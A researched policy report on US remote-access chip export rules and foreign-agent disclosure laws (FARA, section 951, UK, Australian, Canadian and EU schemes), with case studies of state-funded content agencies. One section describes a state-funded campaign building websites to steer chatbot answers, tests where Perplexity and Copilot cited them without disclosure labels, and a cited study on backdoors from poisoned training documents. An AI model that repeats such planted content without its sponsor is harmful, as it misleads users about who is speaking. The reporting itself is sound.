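The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, or to pass them on, when the seller has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to certain foreign-headquartered companies. It covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. The interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

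"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the bureau adds together data centres that work as a linked whole. An operator therefore cannot stay under the limit by spreading one Chinese customer across connected sites.

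The rule also covers later changes of use, which the arms trade handles with a promise not to re-export. If a data centre buys chips for a permitted purpose and then starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold, it needs a licence, even if its current operator had no part in the original purchase. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see in online shops and on social networks.

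The bureau requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. The bureau does not mention a signed end-user certificate in its summary of the rule. According to JD Supra, the earlier AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 did require some recipients of chips to certify that they would not transfer them outside 18 listed destinations, even by renting out access through the cloud. The bureau never enforced that rule and has now rescinded it.

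Another American rule, from January 2026, comes closest to requiring customers to name their own customers. According to PolicyRisk's summary, exporters of certain licensed chips must give the bureau a list of intended remote users who are located in, or have parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Exporters must also verify the recipient's customer checks and limits on remote access.

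| Measure | Status | Whom the seller must identify | Does it reach the customer's own clients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's cyber declaration | Published December 2021 | The buying state | No, it assumes that the buyer is the user |
| US cloud proposal | Still a proposal in mid-2025 | Foreign account holders and their owners | Only the customers of resellers |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Rescinded, never enforced | The recipient of the chips | It limited whom the recipient could serve |
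| January 2026 chip rule | Issued | Remote users in eight places | Yes, if they use the computing power |
| November 2026 rule | In force | Customers and their owners | Yes, if they are covered companies above the threshold |

### How far the rules reach down the chain

The November 2026 rule reaches a customer's client because it covers computing power that a data centre supplies, directly or indirectly, "to or for" a covered company. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, on behalf of Alibaba. A check on Speedmatrix's shareholders would not necessarily have revealed the arrangement, because Alibaba could be the client without owning any of the firm. Under the new rule, the licence requirement can still apply because the computing power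 was for Alibaba.

Ownership checks also have weaknesses. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) reports that one of the two companies changed its name after the US government blacklisted its Chinese parent. An official who searched for the old name could have missed the company.

The legal definition of "knowledge" determines how much sellers have to ask. In US export law it includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. Arms exporters have often used a certificate as proof of good faith, but a data centre that ignored obvious signs of a Chinese client could not use ignorance as a defence. The rule is only weeks old, so there is no enforcement record yet to show how strictly the bureau will interpret "knowledge".

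The bureau lists "weaponized disinformation" among its concerns about advanced AI, but its rules will hardly affect political content because they cover large amounts of computing power, and propaganda needs very little. One server running an open-weight model could match the French agency's 8,913 articles in less than a day. A Chinese ministry that bought finished articles from an agency in Lisbon would fall far below the threshold.

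The computing rules suit services in one respect, because they tie the seller's duty to whoever the service is for and renew it when the use changes. A seller of rented computing power can act on that duty because it sees large, steady loads month after month and can stop supplying them. A model provider can also observe use over time and cut off service, but an agency's prompts may not show whom the work is for.

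## What must an agency disclose under foreign-agent law?

Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), an agency that does political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign client must register with the Justice Department, file its contracts and label what it distributes. The filings are online, so a model provider can read them. FARA makes the hired firm responsible, whereas end-user certificates rely on the buyer's word and the new American computing rules rely on the seller's checks.

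### Who counts as an agent

A foreign principal can be a private company, association or person abroad as well as a state, according to the law firm Covington's guide, *The Foreign Agents Registration Act (“FARA”)* (2026).

The definition of an agent is just as broad, covering anyone who acts for a foreign principal at its "order, request, or under the direction or control", even without a contract or a fee. "Request" is the vaguest of these words, and courts have done little to clarify it. The Justice Department says it looks for evidence of "tasking", meaning that the principal gave the agent a job to do.

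Sharing a government's views does not make a group its agent. The American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), for example, does not register because, by its own account, it takes no direction from any foreign government and gets its money from Americans. Quincy Institute's *The Eighth Front*, a critical study of Israel's influence spending, contrasts AIPAC with the firms Israel now hires directly, which must register.

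The law also covers a firm that takes its orders from a middleman. Under the statute, an agent may act for the foreign principal itself or for a person "any of whose activities" the principal directs, controls or mainly pays for. Because of the word "any", an advertising group with hundreds of clients can be such a middleman even if the foreign state directs or funds only the activity in question. If the middleman is a foreign company, it is a foreign principal too.

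FARA is harder to enforce against an agency that does not know it is working for a state, because the law's criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations. If an American consultancy secretly acting for a foreign ministry hired an agency and described the job as its own, the agency might commit no crime by failing to register.

### Which work counts

An agent must register once it does any of four kinds of work within the United States:

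- **Political activity.** This means trying to influence officials or any section of the public on US policy, or on the interests, policies or relations of a foreign government or party.
- **Publicity and advice.** The statute names public relations counsel, publicity agents, information-service employees and political consultants.
- **Money.** Collecting or paying out funds in the principal's interest is enough.
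- **Representation.** This covers putting the principal's case to US officials, usually in person.

Content agencies fit most easily under the statute's definition of "publicity agent", which covers anyone who publishes or distributes information of any kind, including through advertising. In 2019 a federal court in Florida applied the term to a company that had agreed to broadcast radio programmes made by a government-owned news agency. The act sets no minimum for the work involved, so a single policy report can be enough to bring an agency under it.

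The Justice Department has read some of these categories more narrowly than their wording suggests. For instance, it has treated political consultants as agents only if they also engage in political activity. But it has read the phrase "within the United States" more broadly. The department's FARA Unit, which runs the register, has advised that an online platform "clearly viewable in the United States" can meet this requirement, and in 2017 it rejected the argument that people working abroad need not register. The federal courts have not ruled on this broader reading.

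If the unit is right, a Lisbon agency that writes for American readers on behalf of a Gulf ministry has to register. Harbour Lane, the invented agency, probably does not, because its own government is paying for the posts about the delayed hospital, and they are for residents of a city in its own country. FARA deals with foreign influence on Americans and does not cover a government that secretly addresses its own citizens.

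### The exemptions

Only about 550 agents are registered. Covington attributes this partly to widespread non-compliance but mainly to exemptions, several of which have unclear limits.

| Exemption | What it covers | Can an agency use it for a foreign ministry? |
|---|---|---|
| Private trade | Private, non-political work that furthers the principal's genuine trade | Not for political content |
| Activities not mainly serving a foreign interest | Mostly political work that directly furthers a foreign company's business | No, if a government directs the work or the work directly promotes its public or political interests |
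| Registered lobbying | Agents of private foreign clients who register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead | No |
| Legal practice | Lawyers acting in court and in certain official proceedings | Not for publicity |
| Scholarship, religion, science and the arts | People engaged solely in such work | Not if they engage in political activity |

The second exemption is probably the most used. State-owned companies can also use it, which makes the dividing line hard to draw. The FARA Unit decided in 2018 that helping a foreign state bank look more suitable to American banks directly promoted a government's interests. In 2025 the Justice Department proposed a broader test of whether the main interest served is domestic or foreign, but the existing rule still applies.

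An agency can seldom use any of these exemptions for political content if its client is openly a ministry, but it can often use the second or third if the client appears to be a private company. The lobbying exemption does not apply if a foreign government is the "principal beneficiary" of the work, and the agency can apply that test properly only if it knows who benefits.

### Section 951

Prosecutors also use 18 U.S.C. 951, a separate statute that is easily confused with FARA. Section 951 makes it a crime for anyone other than a diplomat to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the Attorney General. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, compared with five for a wilful breach of FARA.

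Section 951 is narrower because the client must be a foreign government or one of its officials, and the agent must have agreed to operate under its direction or control. A request is not enough. It is wider because the work need not be political, so someone who follows a dissident for a foreign security service can violate it without publishing anything. The statute excludes people engaged in a legal commercial transaction.

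A FARA registration can serve as the notification that section 951 requires, but a section 951 notification does not count as FARA registration. Section 951 creates no public file of contracts or content and requires no label. A covert agent can go to prison for violating it, but a provider trying to identify an agency's client will learn who the client is through section 951 only when prosecutors bring a case.

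### What goes into the register

An agent must register within ten days of taking on the role and before starting work. The registration must identify the foreign principal and include the contract, or a full description of the arrangement if there is no written contract. The agent must report changes to the contract within ten days.

Staff register individually on a short form. Its instructions exempt only people who do nothing to further the foreign principal's interests or whose work is clerical (Clock Tower X, 2026). Clock Tower X, an Ohio firm working for Israel, filed the form for a graphic designer. Under these instructions, a copywriter who prompts a model to write a ministry's articles would normally have to file one too.

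Within thirty days of the end of each six-month period, the agent must report what it did, received and spent. These statements can be detailed. Targeted Communications, another firm working for Israel, recorded 61 political activities with media networks in September 2025, 27 of them with Fox News.

Finally, the agent must file copies of its "informational materials" within 48 hours of starting to distribute them. Each item must carry a conspicuous label naming the agent and the principal, which is the only part of the scheme that the audience is likely to see. Israel's campaign aimed at American readers and chatbots is a good test of all these duties because it used several layers of firms and produced many filings.

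### Israel, Havas and Clock Tower X

Israel's foreign ministry commissions the work through the Government Advertising Agency (LaPam). LaPam engages Havas, a French advertising group, whose German company in Frankfurt hires American firms. One of these is Clock Tower X, run by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. A Havas employee told the Quincy Institute that Israel used a middleman because it needed creative agencies and media contacts. The foreign-agent filings name Israel.

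Clock Tower X drafted the first contract, worth $6 million, on 27 August 2025, according to Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's online magazine. Shaw (2025) reported in *Israel’s New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* that the firm registered on 18 September. Havas was to pay $1.5 million a month for four months, and Clock Tower X was to add matching funds. In return, the firm promised at least 100 original pieces and 5,000 variants of them every month, mostly for Gen Z audiences, and 50 million paid impressions (displays of an advertisement or post).

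Poulson reported in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* that a filing of 26 December raised the contract to $9 million. Clock Tower X (2026) filed a new contract exhibit in June 2026 with a one-page schedule from Havas Media Germany. The schedule lists seven monthly items, from April to October 2026, each described only as "Digital Advertising". Each item is for $4.5 million, for a total of $31.5 million.

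The Quincy Institute puts the total at $46.5 million over a year, which probably combines the June schedule with the roughly $15 million that Clock Tower X had already received. The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026) took the $15 million figure from a filing that also showed where the money went. About $6 million went to SparkFire Technologies, an AI chatbot company, and just under $5 million to Portman Road Strategies, a firm run by a Republican strategist. More than $500,000 paid for advertising with a subsidiary of Salem Media, where Parscale is an executive.

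Anyone who read only the contracts would miss these payments. The schedule for the $31.5 million is even less informative than the first contract, which at least set monthly quotas. In the June exhibit, the answer to the question about what Clock Tower X does for its principal is "Activities consistent with the registration".

### Who appears as the client?

Clock Tower X entered "HAVAS Media Network" as the foreign principal on the June exhibit. Israel appears lower down, where the work is described as supporting "Havas' engagement by the State of Israel" for a campaign against antisemitism. The Department of Justice index lists the same exhibit under "State of Israel via Havas Media Germany GmbH".

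Both entries are defensible, because Havas Media Germany is a foreign company that gives Clock Tower X its instructions and Israel is the state behind those instructions. But someone who searches by client will get different results depending on which entry is used. Other firms in the chain name their clients in still other ways. Targeted Communications Global's *Supplemental Statement* (2025), for example, names Israel's tourism ministry, "through Havas Media Group USA LLC", and lists the foreign ministry separately.

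The index also has smaller inconsistencies. Of the 50 Clock Tower X filings it shows from 18 May to 2 August 2026, four list the registrant as the number 7649 instead of by name. A search by registration number or country would find more filings than a search by name.

Tracing payments beyond the registered firm depends on how fully that firm reports them. Responsible Statecraft found that Targeted Communications withheld the name of a consulting firm to which it directed $750,000. FARA requires enough detail for meaningful public evaluation, and critics argued that omitting the recipient's name did not meet this requirement.

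### The label and the chatbots

The first contract required Clock Tower X to build websites "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Israel was paying for web pages that chatbots would draw on when people asked about Israel. The firm set up at least 11 sites, each with its own name and theme, such as Allyvia on the US–Israeli alliance and Paxpoint on peace. According to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*, they look like independent organisations at first glance.

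All of them carry a label. The label on an Allyvia article that Clock Tower X filed in February 2026 is below the copyright line. It attributes the material to Clock Tower X "on behalf of the State of Israel" and refers readers to the Justice Department for more information. Advertisements that Clock Tower X filed in August have the same wording. Parscale told the Examiner that the filings explicitly disclose all the sites and show the firm's commitment to transparency.

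The sites are therefore difficult to classify as either open or covert. A reader who reaches the bottom of an Allyvia page can find out who is behind it, but one who stops at the name and mission statement will probably think Allyvia is an independent group. A newer site in Israel's campaign, IsraelFact.com, has the much clearer label "Israel pays for this site." Thakker (2026), in *SCOOP*, counted at least 119 articles on the site in a month.

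The label is even harder to find for chatbot users, because a chatbot may leave it out when summarising the article. The Intercept points out that they would have to ask for sources, follow the link and scroll to the end of the page to see it.

Three news organisations tested whether chatbots used the sites. Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas in language taken from one of the sites, and none of them appeared as a source (*Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*, 2026). The Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite them either. However, Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (July 2026) reported that the campaign was working.

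Drop Site News asked Perplexity, an AI search service, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited Parscale's sites. Drop Site then asked several chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the connection to Israel, but Perplexity and Copilot did not.

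The reports that chatbots cited the sites without passing on the label are supported for two services, on a small number of questions. The negative results from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude don't contradict those reports, since those are different products, and they don't prove that those three never cite the sites. Anthropic told the Examiner that Claude relies on outside search infrastructure and that its results can vary from one moment to the next.

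Drop Site's broader claim is weaker. A citation does not show that the site changed the answer, because Perplexity might have said "Yes" without it. Drop Site also mentions an Anthropic study in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor in a model. A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted in training data, which is different from persuading a chatbot to take one side of a political argument. Parscale's team claims success but has declined to publish data.

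Disclosure labels go missing more easily outside websites. Since November 2025, groups called Friends for Peace and Partners in Peace have sent Americans text messages that link to Clock Tower X's material. SparkFire's software conducts the conversations and adapts its messages to each recipient. A FARA lawyer told Responsible Statecraft that the texts should carry a disclaimer, according to the Quincy Institute.

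### Do the filings mention AI tools?

The filings mention AI as a target and sometimes as a service the registrant buys, but not as a tool for writing the content. The first contract names MarketBrew AI, which predicts how search engines will rank a page. Clock Tower X used it to make pages more visible. The June exhibit mentions no AI tool. SparkFire appears among the recipients of money, but The Intercept had to find out for itself what the company does.

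FARA does not require an agent to disclose how it produced its material. A subscription to a model might appear among an agent's expenses, but it would be a tiny item in a $31.5 million contract, and it would not appear if a subcontractor had paid for it. A quota of 5,000 variants a month suggests that Clock Tower X automated some of the work, but does not show which model, if any, the firm used.

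Piro, an American advertising firm also in the Havas chain, provides a clearer example. It runs the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which published more than 100 articles in under a month. For *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, 404 Media ran three of them through Pangram, an AI detector, which classified everything but the bibliographies as machine-written. Detectors make mistakes, and three articles are a small sample. In the filings, as quoted by 404 Media, Piro promises "factual, source-supported informational materials" and does not mention AI. It had nevertheless filed copies of the articles and put the required disclosure at the foot of every page.

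### What a model provider could learn, and when

If Clock Tower X or Piro held an account with a model provider, the provider could discover the state client without asking the agency, by comparing its business customers with the 550 or so registered foreign agents. It would then have the contract, the client's country and the names of staff and subcontractors.

Staff names might be the most useful disclosure. The Intercept found that 14 of the 18 people on Clock Tower X's team worked for another firm, Convergence Media. A model account could easily be in the name of Convergence or one of its employees, and a check on "Clock Tower X" would then find nothing.

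A provider could also make the connection by searching its stored outputs for the text of articles filed in the register. An agency must file within 48 hours of publication, so if it files on time, the provider may still have the original request. The search would fail if the agency had a zero-retention arrangement, used a cloud platform that did not share prompts, or had thoroughly rewritten the output.

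Even from a successful match, the provider would learn only that its customer works for a state. It would not learn which other jobs on the account were for the same client, or whether the customer had broken the provider's rules. The register also omits work the agency failed to declare and content aimed at audiences outside the United States.

The speed of disclosure depends on the type of information.

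| Information | When it arose | When it was filed |
|---|---|---|
| Clock Tower X's first contract | Drafted 27 August 2025 | 18 September 2025 |
| Its price for April 2026 | Work from 1 April | 7 June 2026 |
| An extra $100,000 order for Piro | 20 July 2026 | 29 July 2026 |
| Targeted Communications' activities | Six months to 31 March 2026 | 30 June 2026 |

The Jerusalem Post reported the dates of Piro's order. The June price was disclosed late because Havas and Clock Tower X dated the contract 2 June, two months after the start of the period it covered. Clock Tower X then filed the contract within five days.

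Copies of content appear in the register soonest. Clock Tower X made 50 filings between May and early August, of which 38 were informational materials, and in July these arrived every two or three days. Payments take the longest to appear, because an expense from the first week of a six-month period can lawfully stay out of the register for about seven months. The delay can be longer in practice. Targeted Communications Global's *Supplemental Statement* (2026) arrived three months after the period ended, so a meeting in early October 2025 would have become public almost nine months later.

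A provider that checked the register only when it opened an account would miss most of this. It would need to repeat the check regularly and look at subcontractors as well as registrants. SparkFire's messages began reaching Americans in November 2025, but its part in the campaign did not become public until May 2026.

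## How often do agencies escape foreign-agent disclosure?

Nobody knows what share of the agencies working for foreign states fails to register under FARA, because the Justice Department can count only those that do. The evidence is better on how well registered agents follow the rules, how often the department acts against unregistered ones, and how hidden clients were discovered in the cases it brought.

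### The 2016 audit

The most detailed compliance check was the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the National Security Division’s Enforcement and Administration* (2016), for which auditors read the files of 78 of the 360 active registrants, choosing ones that seemed risky.

| Duty | What the auditors checked | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Register within ten days | 13 new registrants | 8 late, by 7 to 343 days |
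| Report new contracts within ten days | 86 contracts | 49 late, by 57 days on average |
| File a statement every six months | 78 registrants | 39 missed at least one deadline |
| File copies of content within 48 hours | 457 dated items | 278 late |
| Label content | 498 items | 234 without a label |

Twelve of the 78 had stopped filing or were more than six months behind. The FARA Unit thought that those who had stopped had probably finished their work without telling anyone.

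Failure rates across all registrants were probably lower, since the auditors picked risky files. The label figure also leaves out one registrant that sent in 780 items, many late but all labelled. Including it reduces the unlabelled share from 47 to 18 per cent. Even so, these agents had already told the government about a foreign client, and many still kept the public waiting months for disclosure.

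The unit had eight staff to look for those who had not registered. They searched publications, websites and lobbying records for signs of a foreign client, and sent about 130 letters of inquiry in ten years. Thirty-eight recipients were required to register and did so. The others either had no such duty or were still under inquiry. About three in ten letters therefore led to a registration. This is not an evasion rate, because the unit wrote only to people whose foreign connection was already visible and would have missed agencies that hid their clients well.

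The unit also had no power to demand documents from someone who denied having a foreign client. The inspector general thought such a power would be useful but wanted strict controls on it.

FBI agents told the auditors that the wish to avoid registration often comes from the hired agent, who needs to look independent, and that foreign clients are typically indifferent. The FARA Unit disagreed about the clients. If the FBI agents were right, a content agency has a strong reason not to register, because an article that appears independent is worth more to the client than one with a government label.

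### Why registration counts cannot measure evasion

Active registrants peaked at 916 in 1987 and fell to 360 by the end of 2014. The unit's staff blamed the decline on filing fees that began in 1993 and a 1995 law that let many lobbyists for foreign companies register elsewhere. The inspector general could not confirm either explanation.

Numbers then recovered. According to Holland & Knight's *Foreign Agents Registration Act Registration Increases*, the number of new registrants, not counting individual staff, rose from 69 in 2016 to 102 in 2017. Covington's recent figure of about 550 active agents is well above the 2014 total, and the law firm Saul Ewing's annual review, *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), shows another slight rise in 2025. The current total is uncertain. PolicyRisk's *Foreign Agent Supplemental Statement Form Revised* summarises a government notice that assumes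 only about 366 registrants will file six-monthly statements. This is lower than Covington's figure, perhaps because the estimate is old.

A rise in registrations can mean that foreign governments are hiring more agents or that more agents are obeying the law. The fall in the 1990s probably had little to do with either, since Congress had changed who needed to register. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)* (2026) notes that the data exclude work done under an exemption. It also found that public relations was the most common registered service between 2001 and 2021, appearing in 59.7 per cent of entries. Many publicity firms therefore register, but the figure does not show how many others should have.

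Nebraska has required agents of "adversary nations" and foreign terrorist organisations to register since October 2025, with penalties of up to $50,000. The Nebraska Attorney General (2026) reported no registrants in the first six months. An empty register could mean that Nebraska has no such agents or that none of them registered.

### How enforcement rose and then narrowed

Congress passed FARA in 1938 after a committee found that Nazi Germany was spreading propaganda through American firms and citizens. Prosecutors used the law heavily during the Second World War but seldom afterward. Between 1966 and 2015 they brought seven criminal cases, and only three ended in a conviction or guilty plea on a FARA charge. The Justice Department had also not sought a court order to make anyone comply since 1991.

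The audit and alarm over Russian interference in the 2016 election changed this. Justice Department officials reported that prosecutors charged more than twenty people and entities in cases involving FARA in 2018, more than in the previous fifty years. That total probably includes the 13 Russians and three companies indicted over the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg business that ran fake American social media accounts, so it overstates the pressure on ordinary agencies. In 2019 the department won its case against the Florida company that broadcast Russian state radio, its first civil action under FARA in 28 years.

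On her first day in office in February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi issued a memo limiting criminal charges under FARA and section 951 to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". She told the FARA Unit to concentrate on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance. She also disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had led the department to open a number of criminal influence investigations, according to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026). An agency that quietly writes articles for a foreign ministry does not fit the memo's description of espionage, though its work is close to what Congress had in mind when it passed FARA in 1938.

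Saul Ewing reports no significant new prosecutions in 2025. Mayer Brown stresses that enforcement did not halt, because prosecutors continued most of the cases they had inherited. For an agency deciding whether to register, the lack of new cases probably matters more.

Foreign-agent prosecutions had mixed results in 2026. In May a Miami jury convicted David Rivera, a former congressman who had signed a $50 million contract with a subsidiary of Venezuela's state oil company, according to FARA.us, a site run by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale. In October prosecutors halted their case against Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst, according to Law360's *DOJ To Drop Foreign Agent Case Against Ex-CIA Analyst*. They had accused her of promoting policies in articles and media appearances at the direction of a South Korean intelligence officer. Her alleged activity was closer to content work than Rivera's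 lobbying was.

On 16 September 2026 the Justice Department publicly warned that unregistered foreign agents face civil and criminal penalties. The notice, quoted in the law firm Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, lists "undisclosed agents, intermediaries, false affiliations, covert funding" among the methods that the disclosure laws help to stop. That list fairly describes a state hiring a content agency through a front. Aaron and Hickey (2026), in *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?*, called the announcement unusual, and Wiley thought it might signal more enforcement.

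The first indictments since then do not yet show a return to publicity cases. The Justice Department's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) describes alleged surveillance of a Silicon Valley technology and defence company, which fits the 2025 memo. The department's *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026) concerns a Chinese citizen whom border officers encountered at Detroit's airport in September.

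### When the work ends before the department acts

The Justice Department sued Steve Wynn, a casino developer, to make him register as a foreign agent for lobbying that it said he had done for China in 2017. In *Attorney General v. Wynn*, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the department in 2024. It held that the duty to register ends when the agent stops working for the foreign principal, and the alleged work was over.

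This helps agencies more than lobbyists with long contracts, because a content campaign may last only a few weeks. In 2016, the unit's staff told the auditors that they asked for voluntary registration first and considered court action only after a direct refusal. An agency can finish the job while the two sides are still exchanging letters, and after that no court that follows *Wynn* can order it to file the contract. Prosecutors still have five years from the last act to bring criminal charges, but they must prove that the agent broke the law wilfully.

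The ruling does not bind courts in other parts of the country, though Saul Ewing expects it to influence them. Senator Charles Grassley has introduced a bill that would let the Attorney General order registration after the work has ended. Wiley's *Congressional Spotlight on FARA* found in February 2026 that most bills to amend the act had moved little since they were introduced.

### The proposed rule on exemptions

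An agent can avoid registering if its work does not mainly serve a foreign interest. The present regulation spells this out only for work on behalf of foreign companies, and officials have struggled to apply it to state-owned firms, think tanks and sovereign wealth funds. The Justice Department's *Amending and Clarifying Foreign Agents Registration Act Regulations*, a draft published in January 2025, would deny the exemption in four situations:

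- The agent means to promote a foreign government's or party's political or public interests.
- A foreign government or party influences the work.
- A foreign government or party is the main beneficiary.
- A government or party directs or substantially finances the work, even indirectly, and the work promotes its interests.

If none of these applied, officials would weigh all the circumstances, including whether the public already knew about the relationship.

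The draft would also delete "directly" from the rule that an agent loses the exemption if its work "directly" promotes a foreign government's interests. Suppose a state airline pays an agency for films about how free and modern its country is. The agency can now argue that the films directly sell tickets and only indirectly promote the government, but that argument would fail under the draft.

The second situation would matter most where a state hires through a middleman. The department notes that influence can pass through an intermediary, so some of those involved may not realise that it began with a government, but they would still lose the exemption. Commenters had asked for a test based on the agent's intentions, and the department refused because it would then have to disprove whatever intentions the agent claimed. An unwitting agency would therefore have to register but would not face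 prison.

The Justice Department had not issued a final rule by early December 2026. In August it said it was considering one that would adopt "many, but not all" of the proposals. According to Covington, the department expects the final version to "expand the availability of exemptions commonly relied upon by corporations" and to clarify how to label digital media. That sounds less strict than the draft. FARA.us noted that the department gave no date for a decision.

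In the meantime, agencies can look to the unit's advisory opinions, which apply the present rules to particular cases. FARA.us reported the release of 12 new ones in the second half of 2026. Mayer Brown analysed an earlier batch of 17 that the department posted on its website in autumn 2025 and soon took down. Two of these would help a content agency judge its own position. In one, the unit told the American subsidiary of a foreign state media company to register, although the company had promised only "non-political, cultural and educational programming". In the other, it exempted a film company in which a foreign ambassador held a 20 per cent stake, because the company promised to run as an ordinary business and not to promote the ambassador's government.

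### RT, Tenet Media and the invented investor

RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had a registered American production company until its US channel closed in 2022. In September 2024 federal prosecutors in New York charged two RT employees, Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva, with conspiring to violate FARA and to launder money. According to the indictment, RT had secretly sent nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published political videos for Americans. Prosecutors did not name the company, but their description matched Tenet Media.

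Tenet published almost 2,000 videos, which drew more than 16 million views on YouTube. Its best-known commentators had large followings and said after the indictment that they had been deceived. Prosecutors allege that the commentators were told the money came from Eduard Grigoriann, a wealthy European financier who did not exist. One commentator asked for details of the investor and received an invented biography. That check failed, as many checks on arms buyers do, because the person asking accepted a document from people who had a reason to lie.

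The prosecutors' evidence came mainly from records that outsiders could not see. Bank records showed money arriving through shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius, with one payment described as a purchase of iPhones. In private messages, Tenet's founders referred to their backers as "the Russians". Prosecutors did not disclose what prompted the investigation. The two defendants have not stood trial, so no court has tested the allegations. The indictment did not charge Tenet or its founders.

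An agency can also register for some of its work and hide the rest. Barry Bennett's consultancy, Avenue Strategies, registered as an agent of Qatar's embassy. But Bennett had an associate, Douglas Watts, set up a separate company, Yemen Watch, which never registered. The Justice Department says Qatar financed Yemen Watch separately. FARA.us describes a $773,000 campaign of social media posts, opinion articles, a documentary series and calls to members of Congress, designed to make Saudi Arabia look bad.

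In January 2024, Bennett and Watts made agreements with prosecutors that spared them a trial. These were apparently the first such agreements under FARA to become public, according to Jenner & Block's *FARA Unit Enters Landmark DPAs to Resolve Lobbyists' FARA Violations*. Bennett paid $100,000 and Watts $25,000, together about a sixth of the campaign's budget. A search of FARA filings for Avenue Strategies would have shown its link to Qatar, but Yemen Watch did not appear in them.

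Media cases have not stopped entirely under the 2025 memo. According to Mondaq, a defendant named Wang pleaded guilty under section 951 in 2026. The case involved U.S. News Center, which presented itself as a news site for local Chinese Americans and did not reveal that some of its content came from the Chinese state.

### Registers in other countries

Four other schemes use the same basic idea as FARA, but most cover fewer clients because they focus on states and state-controlled bodies.

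| Scheme | Whose agents | Duty on the hired firm | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Foreign Influence Registration Scheme | Any foreign state except Ireland, with stricter rules at first for Russia and Iran | Register political influence work within 28 days, or almost any work for Russia or Iran within 10 | Open since 1 July 2025 |
| Australian Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme | Foreign governments, parties, and companies or people they control | Register within 14 days | Open since December 2018, reviewed by Parliament in 2024 |
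| Canadian Foreign Influence Transparency and Accountability Act | Foreign states and those acting for them | Register within 14 days | Passed June 2024, register not open at the end of 2025 |
| EU directive on interest representation | Governments outside the EU and bodies acting for them | Register in one member state and keep records | Proposed December 2023, not law at the end of 2025 |

Britain's scheme comes closest to a rule against hidden clients. Under the National Security Act 2023, a firm need not register a public communication if it is reasonably clear that the message comes from the foreign power. An agency can therefore publish an article it wrote for an ambassador to sign without registering, but it must register the arrangement if it publishes the same article under an invented name. People further down the chain can also commit an offence if they knowingly carry out political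 influence work under an unregistered arrangement.

Australia's disclosure scheme has the longest record, and a discouraging one. Prosecutors brought no cases under the scheme in its first five years, and parliament's intelligence and security committee called for extensive reform after reviewing it in 2024. Early on, officials used their power to demand documents from the Australian organiser of a conservative political conference that had an American co-host. Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister, registered in 2021 and complained publicly that officials expected him to list interviews with broadcasters such as the BBC. Listing such interviews does little to help the public find covert campaigns.

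Canada's law covers anyone who agrees with a foreign principal to spread information about a Canadian political process, including on social media. It creates an independent commissioner and allows prison sentences of up to five years. The EU proposal relies on administrative fines and would have governments present the register neutrally, without suggesting that registrants have done something wrong.

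Another EU law, the regulation on political advertising, has applied since October 2025 and places a clearer duty on agencies. It requires firms in the advertising chain to collect the sponsor's identity and pass it to the publisher, who must label the advertisement. The published details include who ultimately controls the sponsor. In the three months before an election, firms may not sell political advertising to sponsors from outside the EU. The regulation covers paid placement and promotion better than free posts from fake accounts, so a firm like LKM, the French agency with seventy fabricated news sites, could still argue that it was publishing news.

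### An agency in one country, a client in a second, readers in a third

Whether most of these laws apply depends on where the influence happens. For example, under the FARA Unit's untested reading of the law, a Lisbon agency that writes for a Gulf ministry must register if its readers are American. If they are Canadian, Canada's law would cover the arrangement on paper. If they are French, the EU proposal would have the agency register in Portugal. If they are Kenyan, none of the schemes described here applies, because each protects the public and institutions of its own territory.

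American firms are a partial exception. FARA covers publicity agents who work inside the United States, so a firm may need to register even when its work targets foreigners. *The Leniency Lobby* (Anti-Corruption Data Collective, 2026) examined registered firms that help clients avoid accountability for corruption or human rights abuses. In over half of the most problematic cases, the lobbying concerned the client's home country, a third country or an international body. The American register can therefore expose a campaign in a country that has no register of its own, although a client can avoid this by hiring an agency outside the United States.

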